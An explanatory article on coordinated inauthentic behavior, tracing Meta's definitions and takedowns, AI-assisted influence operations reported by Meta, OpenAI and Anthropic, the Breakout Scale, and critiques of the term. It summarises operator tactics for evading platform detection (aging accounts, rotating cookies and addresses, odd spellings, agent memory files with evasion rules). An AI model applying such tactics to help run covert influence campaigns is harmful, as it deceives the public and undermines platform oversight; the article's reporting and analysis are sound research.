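# Coordinated inauthentic behavior and AI-powered influence operations

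## What coordinated inauthentic behavior means and how Meta has enforced against it

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls networks of accounts, Pages or Groups that work together to mislead people by using false identities. The company, then called Facebook, popularized the term in 2018, after Russian operators had posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. Meta usually applies its rule against CIB to covert influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are. It has removed hundreds of these networks and publishes regular reports on them.

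Operators now routinely use AI to invent people, write comments and create material for fake institutions. Observers disagree about how well coordinated inauthentic behavior, a category from 2018, fits that work. Some hold that a rule about behavior applies to an operation however it produces its posts. Others think the term was always too vague and left too much to one company's discretion. Some also worry that AI lets operators manage without the networks of fake accounts that Facebook built the rule around.

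### A rule about deception instead of content

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organization that ran social media accounts under invented American names, was hard for Facebook to police by content because much of what such operators post is ordinary political talk. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of the content in these campaigns "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable if sincere users had posted it. A ban on falsehoods or hate speech would miss most of it. Banning the messages themselves would also affect real users, because they repost operators' memes without knowing where they came from, and operators reuse their posts to build an audience. Facebook made both points in a 2021 report, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma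 of coordinated inauthentic behavior*.

Facebook responded with behavior-based enforcement. It removes accounts for how they deceive and coordinate, regardless of what their posts say. This means it takes down posts that it would leave up if someone else had written them. A person who lies alone and under their own name does not break this particular rule.

On July 31, 2018, for example, Facebook carried out a takedown, which is the removal of a whole network at once, usually with a public report. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Facebook, 2018) announced the removal of eight Pages, 17 Facebook profiles and seven Instagram accounts. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, which had names like "Black Elevation" and "Resisters". The Resisters Page had created an event for a protest in Washington against a planned "Unite the Right" rally, and its administrators had recruited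 five genuine Pages to co-host it. About 2,600 users had marked themselves interested. Organizing a counter-protest is normal on Facebook, but this one broke the rules because the administrators misrepresented who they were.

Gleicher wrote in that announcement of "our ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior", so the company already had the phrase, and some version of the rule, before that day, though it is unclear for how long. The emphasis on authenticity was older. In *Hearing Before the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, Stretch (2017) told senators on Facebook's behalf that its users "expect authentic experiences". Meta (2026) includes an April 2018 post about the IRA in its running list of threat disruptions. But Gleicher's short explainer from December 2018, which distinguished CIB from "fake news", listed past CIB announcements only back to July 31.

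### Three wordings of the definition

The definition has three parts: coordination, false identity and deception. Coordination means that the same people direct several assets, which are the accounts, Pages or Groups an operation controls. The false identity is used to deceive, and may be a persona or a Page posing as a local news outlet. A persona is an invented person, with a name, picture and life story, that an operator posts as.

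Coordination alone is weak evidence that behavior is inauthentic. Shannon McGregor, a University of North Carolina researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, has pointed out that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in concert. Those supporters are real people, whereas in astroturfing a few operators fake grassroots support by posing as many independent people.

Facebook and Meta have weighted these parts differently over the years. In 2018 Facebook prohibited people from setting up groups of linked accounts to deceive others about "who they are, or what they're doing". Facebook (2018) used nearly the same words on a press call that October, and so did Sandberg (2018), then the company's chief operating officer, before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The wording doesn't mention a motive, politics or fake accounts, so it could cover a network of real accounts that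 hid its purpose. Facebook also didn't clearly separate coordinated inauthentic behavior from spam. In October 2018 it removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts for breaking its rules against both.

The definition later narrowed. Gleicher's 2019 update put fake accounts at the center of the test for domestic campaigns and reserved the harshest treatment for foreign and government-run operations. Facebook's *April 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) then defined an influence operation as a coordinated attempt to "manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at its core. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) still used that definition. It adds a motive (influence over public debate) and a means (fake accounts), so it excludes deception purely for money and networks that consist mainly of real accounts.

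Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in December 2025, defines CIB as coordinated networks of assets "working together to mislead people using false identities". The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August 2026, keeps that wording. The new definition drops public debate and the strategic goal, and replaces "fake accounts" with "false identities". The change log on Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy page records matching edits to the rule. Meta deleted the condition that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" and a separate ban on government interference, but kept a ban on foreign interference, where the operators are in a different country from their audience. The rule now bans "particularly sophisticated" inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to escape detection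 or look authentic.

The switch to "false identities" matters most where the accounts are real. The December 2025 report describes a campaign across sub-Saharan Africa in which local freelancers, likely working for people in Russia, ran Pages that posed as independent local media. Many used their own accounts, and Meta believes most did not know who was ultimately paying. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages. A test based on whether fake accounts are central fits this case badly, because the deception was in presenting the Pages as independent news outlets. Meta also cited the freelancers' evasion of its political ad checks and their use of fake accounts to return after removal, so it had other grounds for acting. Meta did not connect the policy rewrite to this case. It said it rewrote the policy to simplify and refine the rules and to help uninvolved communities stay online when an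 operation targets or co-opts them.

Read literally, the new definition would also cover a well-run romance scam, but in practice Meta reports fraud in a separate chapter and still uses the CIB label for influence operations. The classification now depends heavily on the word "sophisticated", and Meta decides what qualifies. Critics of the term object to this kind of discretion. Meta's general security page still uses the older "manipulate public debate" definition.

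### What falls outside the category

In the October 2020 *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher explained that CIB typically hides who is behind an operation in order to influence public debate, whereas ordinary inauthentic behavior, the category closest to it, mainly aims to push content to more people, often for money. The two can look alike from outside. Gleicher gave the example of people who used US political issues as bait to draw clicks to sites full of ads or merchandise. The penalties for ordinary inauthentic behavior can also be lighter, such as a warning, reduced distribution or a temporary restriction. Facebook placed spam in this lower tier in 2020 and said that it does not announce routine spam removals.

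Brigading is coordinated harassment, such as flooding someone's posts with comments or sending them repeated direct messages. Mass reporting is the coordinated abuse of Meta's complaint tools to get someone's account or posts removed. Real people can do either under their own names. In September 2021 Facebook added a further rule against "coordinated social harm", which covers groups that organize harm without faking anything. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reported that the company immediately applied the rule to a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory.

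Meta removes far more fake accounts automatically than it does for coordinated inauthentic behavior. Sandberg told the Senate that Facebook had disabled 1.27 billion fake accounts between October 2017 and March 2018. In the same testimony, she put the total for coordinated inauthentic behavior at "hundreds of Pages and accounts". The August 2026 report still shows a gap. It describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan and probably stockpiled for later use, which Meta classifies as fraud. The largest CIB network among the report's case studies, an Israeli influence-for-hire operation, had 1,259 accounts and four Pages. CIB enforcement is slow investigative work on a small number of cases, so the billions of automated removals don't measure it.

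### How a takedown works

Meta's investigations start from leads that it finds itself or gets from outsiders. In July 2018, one investigation began with an IRA account, disabled the year before, that had shared an event hosted by the Resisters Page. Facebook then found that an IRA account had been an administrator of the Page for seven minutes. That same month, the security firm FireEye alerted Facebook to an Iranian network. In late 2024, information from OpenAI led Meta to a network in Ghana built around a fictitious youth movement.

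Investigators next look for technical and behavioral links that show common control. In a long-running Iranian operation known as Endless Mayfly, Meta matched recycled analytics tags, plugins and page footers across websites, which led to a web designer who had operated part of a network that Facebook removed in 2018. The African freelancers looked independent of one another, but they ran the same or nearly the same ads, often within two days, and disguised words with the same odd spellings, such as "4ng0la".

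Facebook has to judge when to remove a network. Chad Greene, then director of security, explained the trade-off in a post that Facebook (2018) reprinted in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* Removing a network early limits the harm but alerts the operators, while waiting lets investigators learn more about them. Facebook preferred to wait until an investigation was finding little new, unless someone was in danger or an important event was near. In July 2018, it acted about two weeks after finding the first accounts because the Washington protest was approaching.

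Attribution means identifying who ran the accounts and, separately, who sponsored them. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, listed four kinds of evidence: political motive, signs of coordination between groups, the operators' techniques, and technical forensics. Facebook declined to judge motive in public because it lacked an intelligence agency's sources. It also would not rely on techniques alone, since by 2018 the IRA's methods were public and anyone could copy them. The July 2018 evidence fell short of what Stamos wanted, so Facebook named no culprit. It still removed the network, because enforcement under the rule requires proof of deception but not the deceiver's identity.

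Meta then removes the whole network, reasoning that piecemeal removal makes it easier for operators to come back. Under the 2019 policy, this included real accounts that took a direct part. The current policy lets Meta leave genuine communities in place when an operation has merely infiltrated or co-opted them. Meta sometimes also acts against the company behind the accounts. For example, it banned Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin, and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

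After removing a network, Meta usually publishes a description of it along with threat indicators, such as web domains and account names, that other platforms and researchers can search for. Meta sorts these indicators by stage of the operation, from acquiring and disguising accounts to evading detection and reaching an audience. It cautions that sharing a listed link does not by itself make a user part of the operation. Meta continues to use automated systems and investigators to detect attempts by the same people to return.

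### The enforcement record

Meta's cumulative figures come from several reports, and the company has not always counted the same thing. The May 2021 figure is from a Facebook threat report on influence operations. The next two are from Meta's review of its 2022 enforcement and its report on the third quarter of 2024.

| As of | Meta's running count since 2017 |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Over 150 networks |
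| December 2022 | Over 200 networks |
| Late 2024 | By origin: Russia 39, Iran 31, China 11 |
| August 2026 | By origin: Russia 53, Iran 41, China 14; 81 countries of origin, at least 135 countries targeted |

Meta's combined total for Russia, Iran and China was 27 networks higher in August 2026 than in late 2024. The increase may reflect more operations, better detection or more disclosure, but the totals do not show which. They include only networks that Meta found and chose to report, and Meta says its reports do not reflect all of its enforcement. The types of network counted also vary. The "more than 200" networks cited on Meta's security page include cyber espionage, brigading and mass-reporting networks.

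Each network also counts as one entry, whatever its size. The Israeli operation, with 1,259 accounts, counts the same as a Russian network from the same report that had 24 assets and about 400 followers. Follower counts can be misleading too. The Ghanaian network had about 880,000 Instagram followers, but most were outside Ghana, and Meta suspected that the operators had used fake engagement to look successful. An Iranian network posed as American activists and students, and its meme accounts, which posted some AI-generated content, had about 79,400 followers. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a Meta spokesperson called the network's engagement "meaningful but limited".

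The reports have become less frequent, so outsiders now wait longer to learn about removals. Facebook published monthly CIB reports through much of 2020 and 2021. Meta moved to quarterly threat reports in 2022 and announced a twice-yearly schedule in December 2025, saying this would allow deeper analysis. The report labels can also be misleading, since the "H2 2026" report mostly covers the first half of that year.

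### Doppelganger: removal and return

Meta calls Doppelganger, a Russian operation, the most persistent it tracks. The operation used social media accounts and ads to send readers to websites that imitated real news outlets. Meta first reported it in September 2022, as did the research groups EU DisinfoLab and the Digital Forensic Research Lab. That December, Meta attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and Social Design Agency. The European Union sanctioned both in 2023, and the US Treasury followed in 2024.

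Doppelganger's operators adapted to each countermeasure. Meta blocked their domains, and by late 2024 they had stopped posting links to the fake news sites on its platforms. They turned to images with a few words of text, which they tried to run as ads from hijacked Pages with no connection to politics. The images didn't link to any website or build an audience, and Meta reported that its systems blocked most of the ads before anyone saw them. The fake sites stayed online, however, and in January 2025 FDD, a Washington research institute, relayed findings by the group Alliance4Europe that the operation had spread to the social network Bluesky.

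In late January 2026 its activity on Meta's platforms stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same crude ads, now targeting Hungary ahead of an election. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again. Meta also found smaller campaigns run by the same organizations. One, which Meta linked to Social Design Agency, used 21 accounts and Pages posing as local news brands for readers in the EU and Ukraine. It revived the redirects and location filters that Doppelganger had used in 2023 and 2024.

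ANO Dialog ran two more. The Moscow city government founded the organization in 2019, and the US Department of Justice has tied it to Doppelganger's early infrastructure. One network backed the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election and courted Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. The other ran opinion surveys with leading questions, some under the name of a fictitious research institute, and then advertised the results as neutral statistics. Meta also links ANO Dialog to Doppelganger, partly because Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had hired the same contractor.

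Meta argues that constant pressure forces such operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality of their work and limits its reach. The small audiences on its own platforms are consistent with this. The Social Design Agency network, for example, had about 1,300 followers. But those audiences are weak evidence about reach elsewhere, and Meta noted in early 2025 that Doppelganger appeared to be running at higher volume on other services. Low reach may not discourage the operators much, because they work for hire, as Meta pointed out in the same report, and their clients pay them to keep trying.

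## The case that the category still works: what Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic report

The simplest defense of Meta's category is that AI changes what fake accounts post but little else about running them. An operator with an excellent text generator still has to register accounts, log in from some device, pay for ads and find people to read the posts. These steps leave records that investigators can compare, regardless of what the posts contain. On this view, better AI writing removes a useful clue, the clumsy English that used to expose many operations, but leaves investigators their main evidence.

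AI output has sometimes helped investigators detect influence operations. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations at OpenAI, told EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks disinformation, about a network he exposed in 2019 that used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Reverse image searches couldn't trace these faces the way they could trace stolen photos, but the generator put the eyes in the same place in every image, and a colleague built a tool that found such faces at scale. Clues like this tend not to last. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a scam network had started removing em-dashes from its text after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing. Investigators therefore have to rely on accounts, devices and payments, which are harder to disguise.

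### AI in the networks Meta removed

Every CIB network that Meta described in August 2026 used some generative AI. The uses ranged from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. Meta considered this a real change from a year earlier, when AI content was still an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

Fake personas are now more complete. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts that combine an AI-generated profile photo, videos of the same invented person, and supporting biographies or articles written by AI. The ANO Dialog network that supported the "Strong Armenia" party made videos that matched its personas' profile photos. One of its likely AI-generated personas was "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Keeping a face consistent across photos and videos used to take a lot of manual work.

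The Israeli influence-for-hire operation automated its comments. Its operators ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, probably for several clients. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists in countries such as France, Australia and Gabon. The operators surrounded them with clusters of cruder fake accounts connected to an AI service through its API, which lets software query a model automatically. These accounts left comments that fit each post, which made the main accounts look popular and helped them reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may be fake, since the scheme was meant to inflate popularity.

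Meta says it identified the period's networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that these are hard to mask entirely even with AI. For example, Russian operators targeting Hungary renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before their campaign began. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but one cluster of its accounts then posted identical text within moments of each other. Better articles would not have made that pattern less suspicious. The Iranian network that posed as American students was more careful, connecting only through US and Canadian proxies, but Meta still found it.

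### What a model provider can see

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are model providers, meaning that they run AI models and can see how people prompt them. OpenAI began reporting on influence operations in May 2024 with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The report defined covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". This definition doesn't require a network of accounts, so one person who publishes articles under a single false name could qualify.

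Anthropic's definition, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is broader still. It covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive, "typically" while hiding who is behind them, so concealment isn't essential. In one of Anthropic's cases, people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik. These outlets don't need fake accounts to reach an audience, so much of that work would fall outside Meta's rule. But Anthropic's own policy still uses the platforms' term and prohibits "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

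Meta has to infer that one operator runs many accounts, whereas an AI provider sees one user writing for many personas. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a campaign about American data centers in which users prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write as Americans of various backgrounds. A user in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Anyone who can read that prompt does not need posting times to prove coordination.

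Providers can also catch an operation while its operators are still planning it, and they sometimes see its internal documents. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft a radio station's employment contracts, which demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it is live and then depends on public research and other companies' data. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. AI providers and the platforms where this content appears therefore need each other's information, and providers also need information from other providers. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan user after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after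 an earlier ban.

### Influence for hire on Claude

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's first detailed influence case, a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. Its clients were in several countries, all outside the United States, and had different aims. The operator gave each persona its own political alignment and used Claude to write replies in the right language. Claude also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, depending on the client's aims. Until then, operators had mostly used models to write, and Anthropic considered this the most novel misuse it had found.

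The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. Nothing they posted went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred slow, sustained engagement that promoted moderate political views. The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any government.

OpenAI later used details that Anthropic had published to connect this service to an actor it had already banned in 2024, in a case it called "A2Z". This is good evidence that sharing information works, but it also suggests that the actor kept operating after losing access to ChatGPT.

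Anthropic described nine more influence cases in September 2026. The case of LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, best supports the behavioral view. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to the agency, along with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Claude rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences. But on September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. They also shared hosting behind a single deployment, which let investigators tie them to one operator.

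Two of the other cases fit this view less well. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Its developers used Claude to build the software that ran the accounts, which made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them and regularly renewed their cookies and internet addresses. So AI was helping to disguise the accounts' traces as well as to produce their posts. It isn't clear how well this worked, because the only figures, including millions of views for one official, come from the company's own dashboards.

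The other case involved people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. They used a shared Claude-based agent, a system that can carry out tasks over many steps, with memory files that held its approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. These shared instructions kept the users' work coordinated, even though they did not share account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic could find the instructions because they were in its model's sessions, but a social media platform would have had to link the accounts by their behavior.

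### Distribution and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale to compare operations. Nimmo set it out in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories are based on how many platforms and communities an operation's material reaches and who picks it up.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Example | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It spreads in one community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets | Anthropic |
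| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | LKM Company's fake news sites | Anthropic |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | OpenAI |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" on African news sites | OpenAI |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian-run research center in Latin America | OpenAI |
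| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these cases | |

None of the first five operations OpenAI reported rose above Category Two. Some later ones rose higher, usually with help from an established outlet or a credible-looking institution. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI placed the Godsin operation at the low end of Category Four. Its Facebook Pages had little success, but African news sites published its articles under the name of a supposed University of Bergen PhD. OpenAI could not find this person in Norwegian research records. The first operation OpenAI placed in Category Five was the research center in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

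Nimmo's main argument is that operators have enough content but too little distribution. He told NPR in May 2024 that people who can generate content will still struggle if they can't put it in front of an audience credibly (Michigan Public, 2024). In the Rybar case, which comes close to a natural experiment, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets with different wording are a small sample, but the gap is so large that the accounts' existing audiences are the obvious explanation.

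Anthropic saw a similar pattern across its nine cases. Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, and it reached the most people where state media broadcast it on radio or television. This supports Nimmo's argument as it applies to AI writing, but AI may still help with distribution. The Israeli network used automated comments for that purpose.

The Breakout Scale measures how far material travels but not whether it changes its targets' behavior, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. A 2026 conference paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and works less well where wide exposure isn't the aim. In the MEK-linked operation, for example, users had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live political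 conversations with his contacts, including some inside Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, which reflects very little of the danger to those contacts.

Companies also have some discretion in applying the categories. Anthropic rated a one-man fake news operation in Bangladesh as Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos spread beyond the channels that posted them, which seems closer to Category Two.

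### The International Burke Institute from both sides

The International Burke Institute was a false front, a fake or secretly controlled organization that gives an operation's message credibility. It presented itself as an Israel-based community of experts and published a "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia and critical of Western countries. OpenAI and Meta both wrote about it in August 2026, which allows a comparison of what each company could see.

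OpenAI started from AI-generated social media posts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who asked for comments in English and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and most promoted the institute's articles. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States and other countries.

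The articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another text called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, probably because someone had machine-translated a Slavic-language draft. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute.

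Meta saw the parts of the operation that ran on its own services. It removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The Pages had about 200 followers and so did the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent around $6,400 on ads, paying in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. On Instagram, Meta found invented analysts, journalists and former officials who spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. It also reported that the operators had posted fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

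OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Most posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than anything Meta removed. OpenAI thought the institution the operators had built was more significant than its audience so far, because they could have scaled it up later.

Meta's category fits this case fairly easily, since the operators used false identities and ran several accounts together. But Meta found the network only after reviewing information from OpenAI, much as it had with the fictitious youth movement in Ghana. Meta's behavioral and technical signals may well have confirmed the links, but they didn't provide the initial lead. If the operators had written their posts with a model that OpenAI couldn't monitor, Meta might have taken longer to notice 24 assets with a few hundred followers. Neither company could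 ban the website, which was the core of the operation.

### The networks nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from operations that someone detected. Meta's August 2026 report covers about a dozen CIB networks, and it would read much the same whether fifteen or several hundred existed. The selection also favors Meta's conclusion, because networks that leave few behavioral traces are the least likely to appear among its cases. Meta can fairly claim that its methods catch some operations that use AI heavily, but we can't tell from lists of removals whether those methods catch most of them.

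Providers also can't directly see what an operation does without their models, as OpenAI's February 2026 report shows. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, none of which seemed to come from its models.

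The user's other reports described a much larger program of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and thousands of fake accounts. Staff had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where no provider sees the prompts. OpenAI learned of the program only because one participant wanted help with editing, and it could not verify all of these details.

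In this case, platforms could evidently still remove accounts and limit reach even though the operators used models that OpenAI couldn't see. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views. In another update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments.

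Reach was not always the goal, though, so low view counts don't rule out harm. The user described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account. Other updates described dissidents who posted less or gave up.

OpenAI responds to the problem of unseen operations partly by arguing that AI use can expose operators. Its investigators found the whole institute through the Burke posts and the Chinese program through the request for editing. OpenAI also uses AI in its investigations, and said in 2024 that its tools had cut them from weeks or months to days. These methods help only when operators use a model that someone monitors.

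Meta argues that automation is still limited by human, technical and organizational bottlenecks. As of August 2026, it had not seen operators extensively using agents that plan and adapt by themselves. But it expects the contest between operators and defenders to depend less on content quality and more on scale and speed of adaptation, and it says the period in which defenders have the advantage is "likely not indefinite".

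## The case that the term is too vague and too much in company hands

Meta's evidence that its rule works comes from cases that Meta chose to label coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies content moderation, objected to this in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Adam Schiff, a US congressman, had just praised Facebook, Twitter and Google for detecting CIB, as if it were an established technical category. But Facebook had coined the phrase about two years earlier. Stamos told Douek that the company nearly called it "coordinated inauthentic activity" but wanted to avoid the acronym CIA. Twitter and Google had different rules.

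### Two words without a threshold

Douek argued that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree. Ordinary campaigning is coordinated, and very little online content is fully authentic, since most people who post want the algorithms to favor them. She listed questions that Facebook's definition left open, such as how many accounts make a network and whether hiding a location or a financial tie makes an account fake.

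One of Douek's examples was a prank on Donald Trump's campaign in June 2020, when TikTok users and K-pop fans reserved tickets for his Tulsa rally to inflate the expected attendance. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan and traded tips on getting phone numbers to sign up with fake details. Facebook's head of security said this would not have been CIB, because it involved no fake accounts and didn't mislead users of the platform itself. Douek doubted that the public would be so relaxed if conspiracy theorists did the same to a Biden rally.

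Her other main example involved 14 large Facebook Pages that seemed independent but posted the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, at the same time and with the same text. Facebook said this wasn't CIB because the accounts weren't fake, though it later admitted the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times had reported that Facebook held back for fear of looking biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputed.

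The Daily Wire case is better evidence of vagueness than Tulsa, where Facebook's answer at least followed from its wording at the time. Meta's current definition refers to false identities instead of fake accounts, and Meta has since removed Pages in Africa partly because they posed as independent media. The Daily Wire Pages might therefore break the rules today, even with the same conduct. A defender of Meta could reply that the company noticed a gap and closed it.

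The label also determines how much the public learns. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and Douek, 2021) examines this effect. Facebook published a description with examples if it called a network CIB, but if it called the same network spam, it only counted the accounts in a large aggregate figure. A company can therefore use the label sparingly to avoid scrutiny, or often to look vigilant.

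Platforms classified the same operations differently. Google and Twitter both disclosed removals of Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that used spam techniques, but as of October 2021 it had not appeared in Facebook's CIB reports. Facebook disclosed US networks linked to the conservative group Turning Point USA and to Roger Stone, a Trump associate. Google and Twitter did not list either network in their own disclosures, even though both had spread across platforms. Twitter's archive covered only state-linked operations, which explains why it left them out, but Google had never published a precise definition.

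Governments share some of the responsibility. The Carnegie Endowment's *Challenges of Countering Influence Operations* (2020) observed that governments had given companies little guidance on which operations were unacceptable, so the companies were deciding this for society. Douek wanted legislators to make platforms explain and defend their definitions, though she conceded that a clear definition might be impossible.

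### Two years of Facebook's disclosures

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tried to assess enforcement using only what Facebook had published. Its paper *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah, 2020) compiled 34 reports from July 2018 to July 2020, covering 78 networks with 23,608 assets.

The networks had spent about $23 million on Facebook ads. Spending had little to do with size. The largest network, from Indonesia, had 1,995 assets and spent $4, while one with 23 assets spent about $1.16 million. ISD found no stated policy on what Facebook did with this money and suggested that the company spend it on fact-checking or digital literacy. The complaint about accountability is fair, but Facebook's revenue was about $70 billion in 2019 alone, so the sum is too small to show that it tolerated these networks for profit.

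ISD's complaints about opacity are stronger. Gleicher wrote in October 2019 that Facebook had announced and removed over 50 networks in the past year, but ISD could find only 42 in the published reports for October 2018 through October 2019. Facebook most often named Russia and Iran as the source of networks, which might reflect where its investigators and their outside contacts were looking, a pattern ISD called "finding what it looks for". Outside tips or analysis contributed to 29 of the 78 removals, so Facebook's own monitoring was missing some cases.

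ISD also described the reported networks as the tip of an iceberg, partly because Facebook had removed 3.2 billion fake accounts in six months of 2019, though most fake accounts have nothing to do with politics. ISD's point about data access was that it had no way to estimate how many networks Facebook missed.

### Sophie Zhang and the networks Facebook left up

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook until 2020, had the inside view that ISD lacked. Her job was to fight fake engagement, and she looked for political networks in her spare time. In Honduras she found what she called a troll farm, run openly by an employee of the country's president. She said in an Associated Press interview, Ortutay (2021), *Facebook whistleblower*, that everyone agreed the activity was bad but couldn't agree on whose job it was to deal with it.

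Zhang told British legislators that Facebook took nine months to open an investigation into the Honduran network and 11 and a half months to remove it, and that the network came back immediately (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). She said she had personally briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity. In Azerbaijan, a harassment campaign run by an arm of the ruling party continued for 14 months after Zhang first reported it. Facebook then removed more than 8,000 accounts and Pages, but the campaign returned within six months, according to a Guardian investigation republished in the Taipei Times (2021).

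The same investigation, The Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021), found that Facebook acted quickly on cases affecting the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, but was slow or did nothing in Afghanistan, Iraq, Mongolia, Mexico and much of Latin America. Zhang told the committee that fake accounts were often easier to remove when she could not tie them directly to a politician. She blamed a conflict of interest among staff who decided how to enforce the rules and also had to stay on good terms with governments. She did not think Facebook was protecting its traffic, since a few thousand fake accounts were a tiny share of activity on the site.

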